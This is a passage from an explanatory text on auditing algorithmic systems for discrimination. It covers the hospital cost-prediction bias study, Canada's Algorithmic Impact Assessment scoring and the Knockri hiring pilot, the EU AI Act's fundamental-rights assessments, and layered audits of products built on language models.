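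Black and White patients with the same score from the algorithm had similar medical costs the next year, but the Black patients were much sicker. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

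The developer had trained the algorithm to predict costs, without using race as an input. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, although everyone in the study had insurance. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and childcare, to distrust of the health system and to discrimination by doctors. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

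To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated swapping a White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That well-known figure was calculated as if the hospital already knew how ill each patient would turn out to be. A real algorithm has to predict this, so the researchers also trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only what each was trained to predict. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

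| What the algorithm predicted | Black patients' share of the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, at a modest price in predicting costs. It did not come near 46.5%.

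Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who ended up in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried having the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers later offered other developers free help, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*.

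Regulators reacted within days of publication. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that two New York state departments told Optum, the UnitedHealth Group company behind the algorithm, to stop using it or disprove the findings. UnitedHealth answered that the study had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost", and that doctors' knowledge of their patients mattered more than the score. No one disputed the first point, and the enrolment figures weaken the second. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* describes a July 2024 letter in which the state's financial regulator told insurers to assess AI systems for unfair discrimination and to look for a less biased alternative if they found a disproportionate impact.

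### Ignoring design and purpose

Mökander and colleagues instruct impact auditors to ignore a system's design and purpose, and the hospital study shows why this can be good advice. The algorithm worked as a predictor of what its developer had built it to predict, so an auditor who accepted that target would have passed it.

The instruction also means an auditor doesn't have to prove what anyone intended, and can count effects that no designer thought of. For the hiring tool, these might include women giving up on applying.

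Taken literally, though, it would have misled the hospital's auditors. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so they were about 1.6 times as likely to qualify as White patients. An auditor who knew nothing about the programme's purpose might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients. The bias appears only when the auditor asks who needed the care, which makes sense to ask because the programme exists to help people with complex health needs.

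The auditor therefore has to separate the purpose of the decision from the target the developer chose for the software. The auditor is right to set the target aside while looking for harm, but has to consider the purpose because it determines which effects count as harm. Knowing the design becomes useful again when looking for a remedy. The researchers could propose one because they knew that the algorithm predicted costs.

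Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, go further and want auditors to ask who chose a system's objective and what alternatives they considered. Otherwise, they argue, an audit may certify an unequal policy because the software carries it out consistently. They agree that auditors should not make policy, but say that choosing what to predict is already a policy decision and that an audit can at least make it visible. The hospital case supports them, because the choice to predict cost looked like a technical convenience but determined who got help.

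### From an effect to its cause

Mittelstadt's example of personalised prices on Amazon shows that a measured effect may reveal little about its cause. If one shopper's screenshot shows a price of $20 and another's, taken at the same moment, shows $24, the seller might be setting prices by location, device or past purchases, or testing them at random. As Mittelstadt notes, comparing the screenshots also does not explain why only certain groups pay more.

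More screenshots would help only up to a point. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, explain that many causal models can fit the same observations, so the data alone usually cannot identify the right one. A researcher also needs an experiment or knowledge from outside the data.

Effects are harder to measure when they are less direct. A price appears on a screen immediately, but a recommendation system might change people's political views over years, while they also read newspapers and talk to their friends. Mökander and colleagues cite the long effort to establish whether Facebook's recommendations cause polarisation. They suggest that legislators may have to define, case by case, which indirect effects matter.

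The cleanest solution is to randomize where the system is used. The employer could use the hiring tool for a random half of its vacancies and leave the other half to recruiters alone. With enough vacancies, the two halves would be similar in everything except the tool, so the tool would be the cause of any wider gap between men and women in the first half, including through its effect on the recruiters who read the scores. The experiment would not show which part of the tool was responsible.

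If the employer has already introduced the tool everywhere, the auditor can compare changes over time with those at a similar employer that never used it. Say the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates was 3 percentage points before the tool arrived and 7.5 afterwards, while at the other employer it went from 2 to 3. The estimated effect of the tool is

(7.5 − 3) − (3 − 2) = 3.5 percentage points.

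This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two gaps would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Nobody can prove that, but the auditor can check whether the gaps moved together in earlier years.

Auditors can also use a fixed threshold to measure effects. Patients just above and just below the hospital's 97th percentile are almost equally ill, but only those above it qualify automatically. Comparing the two groups' later health would give a fair estimate of how qualifying affects patients near the threshold, though not the sickest patients.

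Without any such device, the auditor has to find people who are comparable. *On the impact of predictive analytics driven disease management interventions* evaluates a health insurer's programme that contacted members picked by a model. In the following year, their probability of visiting an emergency department was 3.9 percentage points lower than that of members whom the insurer had selected in its usual way. The researchers also looked at members whom nobody had contacted, and found that the people the model chose would have been expected to need more care. This makes it less likely that the result arose because the model picked healthier people, but it can't rule out differences that the insurer never recorded.

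### An experiment with job advertisements

Outsiders can sometimes run an experiment on a live system without its owner's help. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) did this. An advertiser on Facebook or LinkedIn chooses a target audience, but the platform's algorithm decides who in that audience sees the ad. If more men than women see it, the cause could be the advertiser's choice of audience, the number of men and women online that day, a real difference in qualifications, or the algorithm.

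The researchers bought pairs of advertisements for real jobs with similar requirements, such as delivery driving for Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers include more women. They aimed both advertisements at the same audience at the same time. Qualifications, audience and timing therefore could not explain why one reached more men than the other. On Facebook, the Domino's advertisement reached a larger share of men. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

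Galdón-Clavell cites the study as evidence that a platform can reproduce the gender patterns of existing occupations whatever targeting the advertiser chooses. The study attributes the gap to the platform's delivery of the advertisements, which would not be possible from a count of who saw them. It does not estimate how many women would have applied or got the job, so the severity of the effect is unknown.

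### The data auditors need and seldom get

The hospital researchers were unusually lucky to be able to link each score to the patient's race and later health, and to know what the algorithm was predicting. Their audit needed more than query access, because a query returns a risk score but not the patient's later health. It is therefore an exception to Mökander and colleagues' suggestion that ordinary query access, sometimes with input data, should be enough for an impact audit.

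In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand...*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders (2024) assume that records from live systems usually lack both each person's group and the correct answer for that person. Some correct answers do not exist. For example, an employer can find out how well the people it hired do their jobs, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done.

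The data also leave out people who never applied. Galdon Clavell and colleagues imagine an employer who hires 50 of 100 male candidates and 1 of 2 female candidates, which gives a perfect impact ratio of 1. In another example, a company is so well known for not hiring women that only very strong female candidates apply, and equal hiring rates then conceal a higher standard for women. They recommend using official statistics to compare the applicants with the population. This is how the Barcelona auditors noticed that nobody over 55 was in the data.

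Auditors who do get data may get too little of it. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, tested how much this matters by simulating audits. They trained models to predict reoffending and public health insurance coverage, then measured racial gaps with good data and again with worse data. In one test, where the true gap was 7 percentage points, more than a tenth of samples of 1,000 people and a quarter of samples of 500 pointed to bias against the wrong group. Rerunning a model on data that lacked one important input could also be enough to mislead an auditor.

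Zaccour and colleagues got better results with totals. They gave simulated auditors only the number of correct and incorrect predictions for each group, with random noise added to protect individuals' privacy. With more than 5,000 people, the results stayed reliable even under strong privacy protection. Organisations can therefore release useful figures without sharing individual records, which removes one of the standard excuses for refusing access.

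In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such totals, from tables of past decisions, to investigate the tax administration's system for detecting childcare benefit fraud. Its analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. Researchers studying an American immigration-detention algorithm obtained individual records through court orders. In France, the campaign group La Quadrature du Net had neither records nor access to the family benefit agency's fraud-detection model, so it rebuilt the model and tested it on invented people. This was a functional test, because the group chose the inputs instead of using real cases.

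Totals can hide a disparity if they aren't broken down by the right categories. If Barcelona Activa had released only accurate hiring totals for men and women, with or without added noise, nobody would have found the gap in mid-salary jobs. An auditor who can get only totals should therefore ask for them by stage, type of job and pay band, and should do so before the organisation decides what to count.

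## Impact assessment before deployment

An impact assessment is a structured procedure for working out whom a system might harm, how badly, and what the organisation responsible could do about it. An employer, for example, can assess a hiring tool before the tool has produced any shortlists. The organisation that builds or buys the system usually carries out the assessment before launch, and some schemes require it to repeat the assessment later.

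### How assessment differs from audit

People often use "audit" and "impact assessment" interchangeably. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute tried to clear this up by dividing the field into four approaches. Two, the bias audit and regulatory inspection, are audits. The other two are both called impact assessments, although one takes place before launch and the other after.

| Approach | Who does it | When | Where the idea comes from | Example |
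|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | Researchers, journalists, data scientists | After deployment | Discrimination experiments | Gender Shades, a test of how well commercial software classified faces by sex |
| Regulatory inspection | Regulators, compliance professionals | After deployment, sometimes repeatedly | Financial audits | The British data protection regulator's draft framework for auditing AI |
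| Algorithmic risk assessment | The system's creators or buyers | Before deployment, sometimes continuing afterwards | Environmental and data protection assessments | The Canadian government's questionnaire |
| Algorithmic impact evaluation | Researchers, policymakers | After deployment | Evaluations of public policy | A Stanford study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania |

The Allegheny tool gives a risk score to staff who decide whether to investigate a report about a child. In 2018 the Stanford researchers compared results before and after the county introduced it. Decisions to investigate had become moderately more accurate and decisions not to investigate slightly less so, with no large or consistent differences between racial groups. A study like this is much more like an impact audit than a form that officials fill in before launch. Most people now use "impact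 assessment" to mean the third approach, risk assessment.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes audits from assessments by their results. An audit has to reach a determination, such as a pass or a fail, so that its readers can act on it. An assessment has an open-ended result, such as a ranked list of risks with reasons for the ranking. An auditor of the hiring tool might report that it fails the four-fifths rule. An assessor might report that the tool could disadvantage people with career breaks, that this would mostly affect women, and that the employer should worry about it more than about a leak of CVs.

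Impact assessors also differ from auditors in how independent they are. In the RAMSES project, eleven European research and policing institutions built software together to trace the malware and payments behind financial cybercrime. One of them, Trilateral Research, carried out the project's ethics assessment. That kind of stake would be a serious conflict of interest for an auditor, but it is normal for an assessor. Insiders also have an advantage as assessors, because they know the plans and can still change them.

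An auditor can also examine an assessment. Lam and colleagues describe "indirect verification", in which an organisation carries out its own tests and assessments and an outside auditor judges the evidence against fixed criteria. They prefer this to having auditors run the tests, partly because people are poor judges of their own work. (All six of them have ties to BABL AI, a company that carries out such audits.)

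### Canada's questionnaire

Since April 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to use an online form to assess new systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for the rest of the federal government, explains the current form in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (last updated in May 2026). A department fills in the form when it starts to design a system and again before launch, and publishes the second version. It must then review its answers on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

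The form has 65 questions about risk. They cover the reasons for automating, the algorithm, the data, and the likely effects on people, including how long they would last and whether they are reversible. The answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. Another 41 questions cover mitigation, for example whether the department consulted anyone, whether the system keeps an audit trail, and how people can challenge a decision. Those answers add up to a mitigation score of at most 77.

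The current score, which determines the level, depends on both:

- if the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, current score = raw score
- if the mitigation score is 80% or more of its maximum, current score = 0.85 × raw score

A department that earns at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points (80%) gets a 15% reduction in its score, and one with fewer points gets no reduction. The current score is then divided by 169 to give a percentage. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

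Suppose a federal department wanted to use the hiring tool. The maximum scores in the table are real, but the hiring tool's scores are invented.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 10 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 27 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 34 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 92 |

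A raw score of 92 is 54% of the maximum, which is Level III. The tool stays at Level III with 61 mitigation points, but one more point lowers its current score to 78.2, or 46% of the maximum, which is Level II.

The level determines which duties apply. The table lists the main ones from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
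|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by qualified experts | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As for Level III |
| Human decision-maker | Optional | Optional | A human makes the final decision | As for Level III |
| Explanation | General, on a website | Individual reasons for anyone refused a benefit or service | As for Level II | As for Level II |
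| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

One mitigation point could therefore determine whether a human has to make the final decision about each applicant. A department might earn that point for something unrelated to human decisions, such as keeping a log of who can use the software.

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing among the aims. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from the previous November, had proposed extending notice, staff training and senior approval to Level I.

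In Lam and colleagues' terms, the Canadian form is partly like an audit, because it produces a definite result. But that result only determines how much care a department has to take, and even the highest score does not bar the department from using a system.

Another rule in the instructions is that a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensibly cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for risk questions it rewards ignorance, because a department that never asked where the hiring tool's training data came from could end up with a lower risk score than one that asked and got a worrying answer.

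### A real hiring tool

In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat used the form to assess its own pilot of Knockri, commercial software that scores job interviews. The Secretariat planned to use Knockri on about 350 candidates for administrative and executive posts.

Candidates record spoken answers to set questions. The software transcribes each answer, and a language model picks out the work-related behaviours the candidate describes. It then compares these with a list of behaviours the question is meant to elicit. If the candidate mentions six of eight listed behaviours, the score for that question is 75%. The overall score is the average across questions.

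Two people in the Secretariat's human resources division filled in the form, and the answers came to 33 risk points:

| Risk area | Points | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 0 | The respondents said that the stakes were not very high, the candidates not particularly vulnerable, and the project not under intense public scrutiny |
| Algorithm | 3 | The algorithm is a trade secret |
| Decision | 1 | The decision concerns employment |
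| Impact | 13 | 4 because the system's users did not develop it, 2 for partial automation, 2 for brief and reversible effects, 5 for "little to no impact" in five areas |
| Data | 16 | 8 because outsiders collected the training and input data, 4 for a connection to other IT systems, 4 for the type, security class and control of the data |

The weights are hard to defend. Connecting the software to another IT system added four points, almost as many as the combined total for the five questions about how the decision would affect people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests, and the environment. The respondents chose the mildest answer to each of those five questions, and more serious answers would have added more points.

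The Knockri form reports a mitigation score of 37, a current score of 28 and Level I, but not how close the result was. An older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had maximum scores of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation. It also had 34 mitigation questions, the same number scored on the form, so that edition very probably applied.

On that scale, the project's 33 points were 26.2% of the maximum, which is Level II. It also had 37 of 46 mitigation points, just above the 80% threshold of 36.8, so it qualified for the 15% deduction. This reduced its score to 28, or 22.2%, which is Level I. With one fewer mitigation point, it would have stayed at Level II.

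One of the 37 points was for having undertaken a privacy impact assessment, and the project's level depended on that point. The respondents wrote about the assessment in the future tense and estimated that it would be completed in April 2024, so it was unfinished when they answered. They may still have followed the rules, because "undertaken" can mean "begun", and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat later published its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations*.

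At Level II, at least one outside expert would have had to review the project, and the Secretariat would have had to tell candidates about the system and analyse its effects on different groups. Level I required none of this. The team had planned some safeguards anyway. A human resources adviser would review every candidate whatever the score, and candidates would get an email about how the platform worked. They could also choose an interview in person or appeal against a result. These safeguards gave candidates a fair amount of protection, but nobody outside the project had to check the form.

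The respondents answered that the system would not use personal information as input, which added no points. A reviewer would have had reason to question this answer, because the input is recordings of candidates' voices, and later in the same form they describe those recordings, along with email addresses, as personal information.

Their answer on economic interests is worse. They said the impact would be little to none because the number of job openings stays the same however an employer selects candidates, and because many candidates presumably have jobs already. The total number of openings does stay the same, but the person who doesn't get the job is still affected. By the same reasoning, a tool that rejected every woman would have no economic impact, since men would fill the posts.

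When the Secretariat's team filled in the form, it relied on the supplier's own evidence that Knockri treats groups equally. The team planned to compare scores across groups itself, "where technically feasible", but only as part of the pilot.

### Who checks the answers

Canada requires a peer review of automated decision systems rated Level II or above. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers should first compare the answers on the assessment form with the available evidence and confirm the level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department resolves it. They then examine data quality, fairness, privacy and security, among other matters. The Secretariat suggests giving reviewers access to the model where possible, and lists source code, bias tests and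 audit trails among the documents they may need. The department must publish the review or a summary of it before launch.

The data science team at Canada's foreign ministry carried out a peer review for the immigration department, IRCC. According to IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, the team aimed to validate the assessment, check the quality of the system and its safeguards, and identify the remaining risk. This is close to Lam and colleagues' indirect verification, although the reviewers worked for the same government as IRCC.

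The assessment's weakness is that a department's own answers determine whether an expert has to review them. No review is required below Level II, so the errors that matter most, those that wrongly place a system at Level I, are the least likely to be found. Knockri and a model that sorts work on employment insurance claims were both rated Level I and did not require expert review. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give the claims model a raw score of 30, which put it at Level I even though its mitigation score of 29 was too low for the deduction.

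Random checks of Level I forms would do much to fix this. The checks could be simple, since anyone who read the whole Knockri form could have noticed the contradiction about personal information.

### The European and international versions

Article 27 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use a "high-risk" system. High-risk systems include software for selecting job applicants.

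The organisation must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It must also identify the specific risks of harm to those people, explain how humans will oversee the system, and set out what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must send the results to the national market surveillance authority, but does not have to wait for approval. It can reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, but must update the assessment when the facts change.

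The duty falls mainly on public bodies and on private organisations that provide public services. Other businesses have this duty only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to set prices and assess risks in life and health insurance. A city council that used the hiring tool would therefore need an assessment, but a supermarket chain would not, even if it rejected far more applicants.

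Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and the other uses it covers. The law firm Shumaker's *EU AI Act* reports that the Council of the EU has given final approval to the Digital Omnibus, the package that amends the Act to make this change.

Unlike Canada's form, the European assessment has no score. This avoids abrupt thresholds like the one at 62 mitigation points, and a council could not use a good audit trail to offset a risk to applicants. But there is also no level that automatically requires an outside expert or a human decision-maker, although other parts of the Act impose duties of that sort, including human oversight, on every high-risk system. The assessment's effect will depend heavily on what the authorities do with the results they receive.

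The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives any organisation guidance on when to assess an AI system, who should be responsible, and what to record about the system's data, uses, foreseeable misuse, benefits and harms. Following the standard is voluntary, and it sets no threshold that a system must meet. It could help the supermarket chain do a careful assessment if the chain chose to do one.

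### Impacts that miss the harm

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins and two colleagues criticised the whole approach in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021). They argue that an "impact" is a measure people construct to hold an organisation responsible, rather than a fact that assessors find. At best, the measure is a good proxy for the harm people suffer. An organisation can complete its assessment honestly and still leave out a harm that nobody has constructed a measure for.

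For example, engineers can calculate an airport's average noise over a year, and the airport can promise to keep it below a limit. But that average may be a very poor measure of the problem for a family woken at four every morning. Whether the assessment covers broken sleep depends on who had a say in choosing the measure.

The same thing happened with the Knockri form. The respondents treated economic impact as a change in the number of jobs, so they left out the loss to a rejected candidate. They also said the system would create no barriers for people with disabilities. A candidate with a stammer might have faced one, although the offer of an in-person interview would have helped.

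Auditors' measures are constructed too, and they can be flawed. The impact ratio ignores the reasons for a gap, and the American hospital algorithm's costs were a poor measure of how ill patients were. But the criticism applies more strongly to assessments, because auditors can check their measures against what happened. The hospital researchers could compare the costs with medical records. Before launch there are no such records, so a badly chosen measure can go unchallenged for much longer.

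Metcalf and colleagues' main remedy is to let the people who may be harmed help define the impacts. *Assembling Accountability*, the group's companion report from the same year, adds that someone outside the organisation must be able to judge the assessment and demand changes, that the public should be able to see it, and that people who are harmed need a way to get redress. For the hiring tool, this could mean asking job seekers who have taken career breaks what worries them before deciding what to measure. They might well mention something the employer had not considered, such as having to explain an illness.

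Canada has moved a little in this direction. The older form gave two of its 46 mitigation points for consultation, and the Knockri team earned both by consulting other parts of its own department, academics and international organisations, though it listed no candidates or trade unions. Consultation is now worth 10 of 77 points, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also asks whether the consultation raised concerns and how the department will address them. But a department that consults nobody can still earn 67 points, five more than it needs for the full deduction. Making consultation a condition of the deduction would give departments a much stronger reason to consult.

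### Whether assessments change anything

In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute found no published case studies of Canada's form in use, and asked for research on whether such assessments change what organisations do. There is still very little such research. During the directive's third review, in 2022, people the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted wanted better assessments that were easier to find. They also asked it to examine whether its existing requirements worked. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* traced how the Canadian process had evolved by August 2024 and reported that the officials in charge call it a work in progress, but it did not measure the form's effects.

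The published assessments also do not cover all of the government's systems. When Canada compiled its first register of AI systems in 2025, officials had to draw on access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions as well. Some of those systems may not need an assessment, because the directive covers only administrative decisions. An outsider who finds no assessment therefore cannot tell whether a department has broken the rule or falls outside it, as with missing bias audits in New York.

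Timing also limits what an assessment can change. The Secretariat had already selected Knockri when its staff completed the published form, and they described the project as in its implementation phase. They recorded that they had considered human interviews and a rival product, but a form completed at that stage was more likely to affect the safeguards than the decision to buy the software.

An organisation can also commission a thorough assessment and then ignore it. Facebook paid for a human rights assessment of its effects in Myanmar, but the Ada Lovelace Institute reports that the company later acted against some of the recommendations.

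The case for assessments as a public record is stronger. Anyone can read the Knockri form, recalculate its score and dispute its reasoning about jobs, which is more than most private employers allow. The people who completed it had to make written claims that a later auditor could test, such as that automated and human scores would agree more closely than two human interviewers usually do.

Canada could also find out, with fairly little extra work, whether its assessments change decisions. Departments already have to complete the form twice, at the start of design and just before launch, but they only have to publish the final version. If they published both, researchers could see which risks a department had reduced between the two versions and which it had merely described differently.

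## How the three methods are combined in one audit

An auditor who uses only one of the methods can miss faults that another would reveal. For example, an auditor cannot find a programming error by reading a completed assessment form, or show that a program's purpose is legal by checking that its code has no errors. The table compares what an auditor could learn with each method about five faults that the hiring tool might have.

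| Fault | Code audit | Functional audit | Impact audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding error: a programmer typed "ten or fewer" instead of "fewer than ten" | Detects and explains it | Detects it if a test application scores exactly ten | May show that oddly few applicants with five years' experience get through, but not why |
| Proxy variable: the tool marks down career breaks | Detects and explains a hand-written deduction; a learned one takes weights and training data | Detects it and identifies the input responsible | Detects and measures the gap between men and women, but not its cause |
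| Unlawful purpose: the employer wants to screen out trade union members | Detects it if the purpose has left a trace, such as a field for union membership | Detects it if the employer has stated the purpose, or if paired applications expose it | Detects it if someone has recorded who belongs to a union |
| Staff ignoring the output: recruiters interview whomever they like | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it | Detects it by comparing scores with decisions; interviews with recruiters can explain it |
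| Shift in applicants: the employer starts hiring nurses with a tool built for office jobs | Cannot detect it from the code, but old training data may explain it | Detects it if the auditor repeats the tests with nurses' applications | Detects a change in results, but not whether the tool or the new vacancies caused it |

Auditors often need one method to detect a fault and another to explain it. An auditor who starts with a gap in the shortlists can use paired applications to find the input responsible, then read the code or the training data to find out how the system came to rely on that input. An auditor who starts with a suspicious line of code has to check records of real applicants to learn whether it has ever affected an outcome.

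The unlawful purpose is the hardest of the five to detect, because an employer who wants to avoid union members is unlikely to write that down. A functional auditor who compares only the stated purpose with the law would therefore pass the tool.

### A procedure for the whole life of a system

In 2021 Mökander, Floridi and two co-authors proposed combining code, functional and impact audits in a continuous procedure that runs alongside a system's development and use. They worried that people tend to look for a broken part whenever something goes wrong. Most serious failures come from mistaken requirements, such as that a hiring tool should imitate past managers, rather than from coding errors, so an auditor can check every part separately and still miss the problem.

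For the hiring tool, the auditor would examine the purpose before anyone wrote the program, read the code each time the supplier changed it, and recalculate the impact ratio regularly after launch. The results would go back to the developers for the next version.

The auditor's duties are limited to checking the organisation's claims and making sure it keeps enough records to answer a regulator or a rejected applicant. Managers remain responsible for repairs. The auditor also works with the developers to choose suitable tests, which creates a temptation to be lenient with them. The proposed remedy is to revoke the licences of both the auditor and the system's owner when a system fails, but this requires a licensing scheme.

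Under the proposal's seven criteria, a good procedure should be holistic, traceable, accountable, strategic, dialectic (meaning collaborative), continuous, and able to drive redesign. These criteria are sensible, but they don't tell an auditor where to start. The proposal also acknowledges that software can change faster than anyone can check it against a fixed specification. Tools that record the state of a program as it develops would help, but auditors still can't verify future versions.

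### Five stages inside a company

Raji and colleagues give much more practical instructions. Their framework is for a company's own auditors to use before launch, and each of its five stages produces documents for the next.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the product is for and whom it might harm | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Interview developers, record who is responsible for what, and start a list of possible failures | Map of the people involved, interview notes |
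| Artifact collection | Check that the developers have documented their work | Checklist, descriptions of the data and the model |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results, chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs | Repair plan, development history, summary report |

The list of possible failures comes from safety engineering, where it is called a failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers write down how a design could fail and what each failure would cause, then deal first with the failures that have the worst combinations of likelihood and severity.

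One of the framework's two invented examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. At the scoping stage, the worst outcome seems to be an annoyed customer. While mapping possible failures, the auditors realise that the booth may not work for autistic people or for people from cultures with other conventions about smiling. The documents they collect show that 77.8% of the people in the training pictures are 45 or younger. The auditors then test the smile detector on images chosen to confuse it and find that it works worse for some groups. They recommend more varied training data and using the detector only if the customer agrees.

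The other example is a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm could break up a family, and a child could die if the tool misses a case. The audit may lead the company to cancel the project, which an audit done after launch can rarely achieve.

The framework makes good use of assessment, documents and functional tests, but it has no impact audit in the strict sense, because nobody has used the product yet. The social impact assessment predicts effects that an impact audit would measure. Raji and colleagues also don't specify how equal a system's results for different groups must be for it to pass. The auditors work for the company they are auditing, which Raji and colleagues acknowledge. They treat internal audits as one check among several, producing documents that outside auditors could use later.

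### Three layers for systems built on someone else's model

Both designs suit a company that builds its own system. Many products now run on a language model that another company trained, so the people who understand the model and the people who see its effects work for different companies. Mökander and colleagues designed three layers of audit for this situation.

| Layer | What the auditor examines | Access needed | What the auditor passes on |
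|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | The model developer's procedures, division of responsibility and sourcing of data | Documents, staff and premises | Intended and prohibited uses of the model |
| Model audit | The trained model before release: performance, robustness, and whether it leaks training data | The model's parameters and training data | The model's known limits |
| Application audit | A product built on the model: whether its purpose is lawful, and its effects on people | Usually queries alone, sometimes input data | Logs of outputs and effects |

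The functional and impact audits are both in the application layer. The code audit has become a "model audit", which covers the source code of hand-written systems and the design, training data and test results of learned ones.

The layers depend on one another. An application auditor can check whether a product stays within the model's intended uses only if a governance auditor has made the developer define those uses. The developer should then use logs from application audits to revise the model, and the next governance audit should check that the developer has a way to receive those logs. Mökander and colleagues want outside auditors for every layer, though not necessarily the same ones, because someone who judges corporate procedures well may know little about neural networks.

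### One finding passed between the layers

Suppose the hiring tool runs on such a model. An application auditor has the employer's records and splits the shortlists by whether applicants had taken a career break:

| Applicants | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| With a career break | 20 of 200 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| Without a career break | 280 of 800 (35%) | 175 of 500 (35%) |
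| All | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 225 of 1,000 (22.5%) |

Within each row, men and women do equally well. The overall gap exists because half of the women have taken a break, compared with a fifth of the men. The tool may not be penalising the breaks themselves, since people who have taken one might also have less recent experience. To test this, the auditor removes the break from the 630 rejected applications that mention one, changes nothing else and resubmits them. If 175 are now shortlisted, the shortlisting rate for this group rises from 10% (70 in 700) to 35% (245 in 700), and the break accounts for the whole difference.

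The auditor sends these results to the model auditor, who tests the same pairs of applications on the underlying model without the hiring tool. If the model treats them alike, the fault is in something the tool's supplier added, such as its instructions to the model. If the model marks down the applications with breaks, other hiring products built on it may have the same fault, and their customers need a warning.

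Suppose the fault is in the model. The governance auditor asks the developer why its tests before release missed the problem. Perhaps every CV in the tests described an unbroken career, and complaints from business customers went to the sales department. The developer adds career breaks to its tests, lists the problem among the model's known limits and gives customers somewhere to report faults. At the next application audit, the auditor checks whether the supplier has acted on the warning, but only the shortlists of new applicants can show whether the repair worked.

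At each handover, someone has to disclose information that may be embarrassing or confidential. The employer has to share data about applicants, and the supplier has to admit a fault to the company it depends on. Mökander and colleagues insist that the audits be coordinated, but do not say who should coordinate them.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Outsiders rarely get enough material to combine the three methods. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED got enough in Rotterdam, a Dutch city that pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017, Rotterdam used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to score each recipient's risk of fraud. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year.

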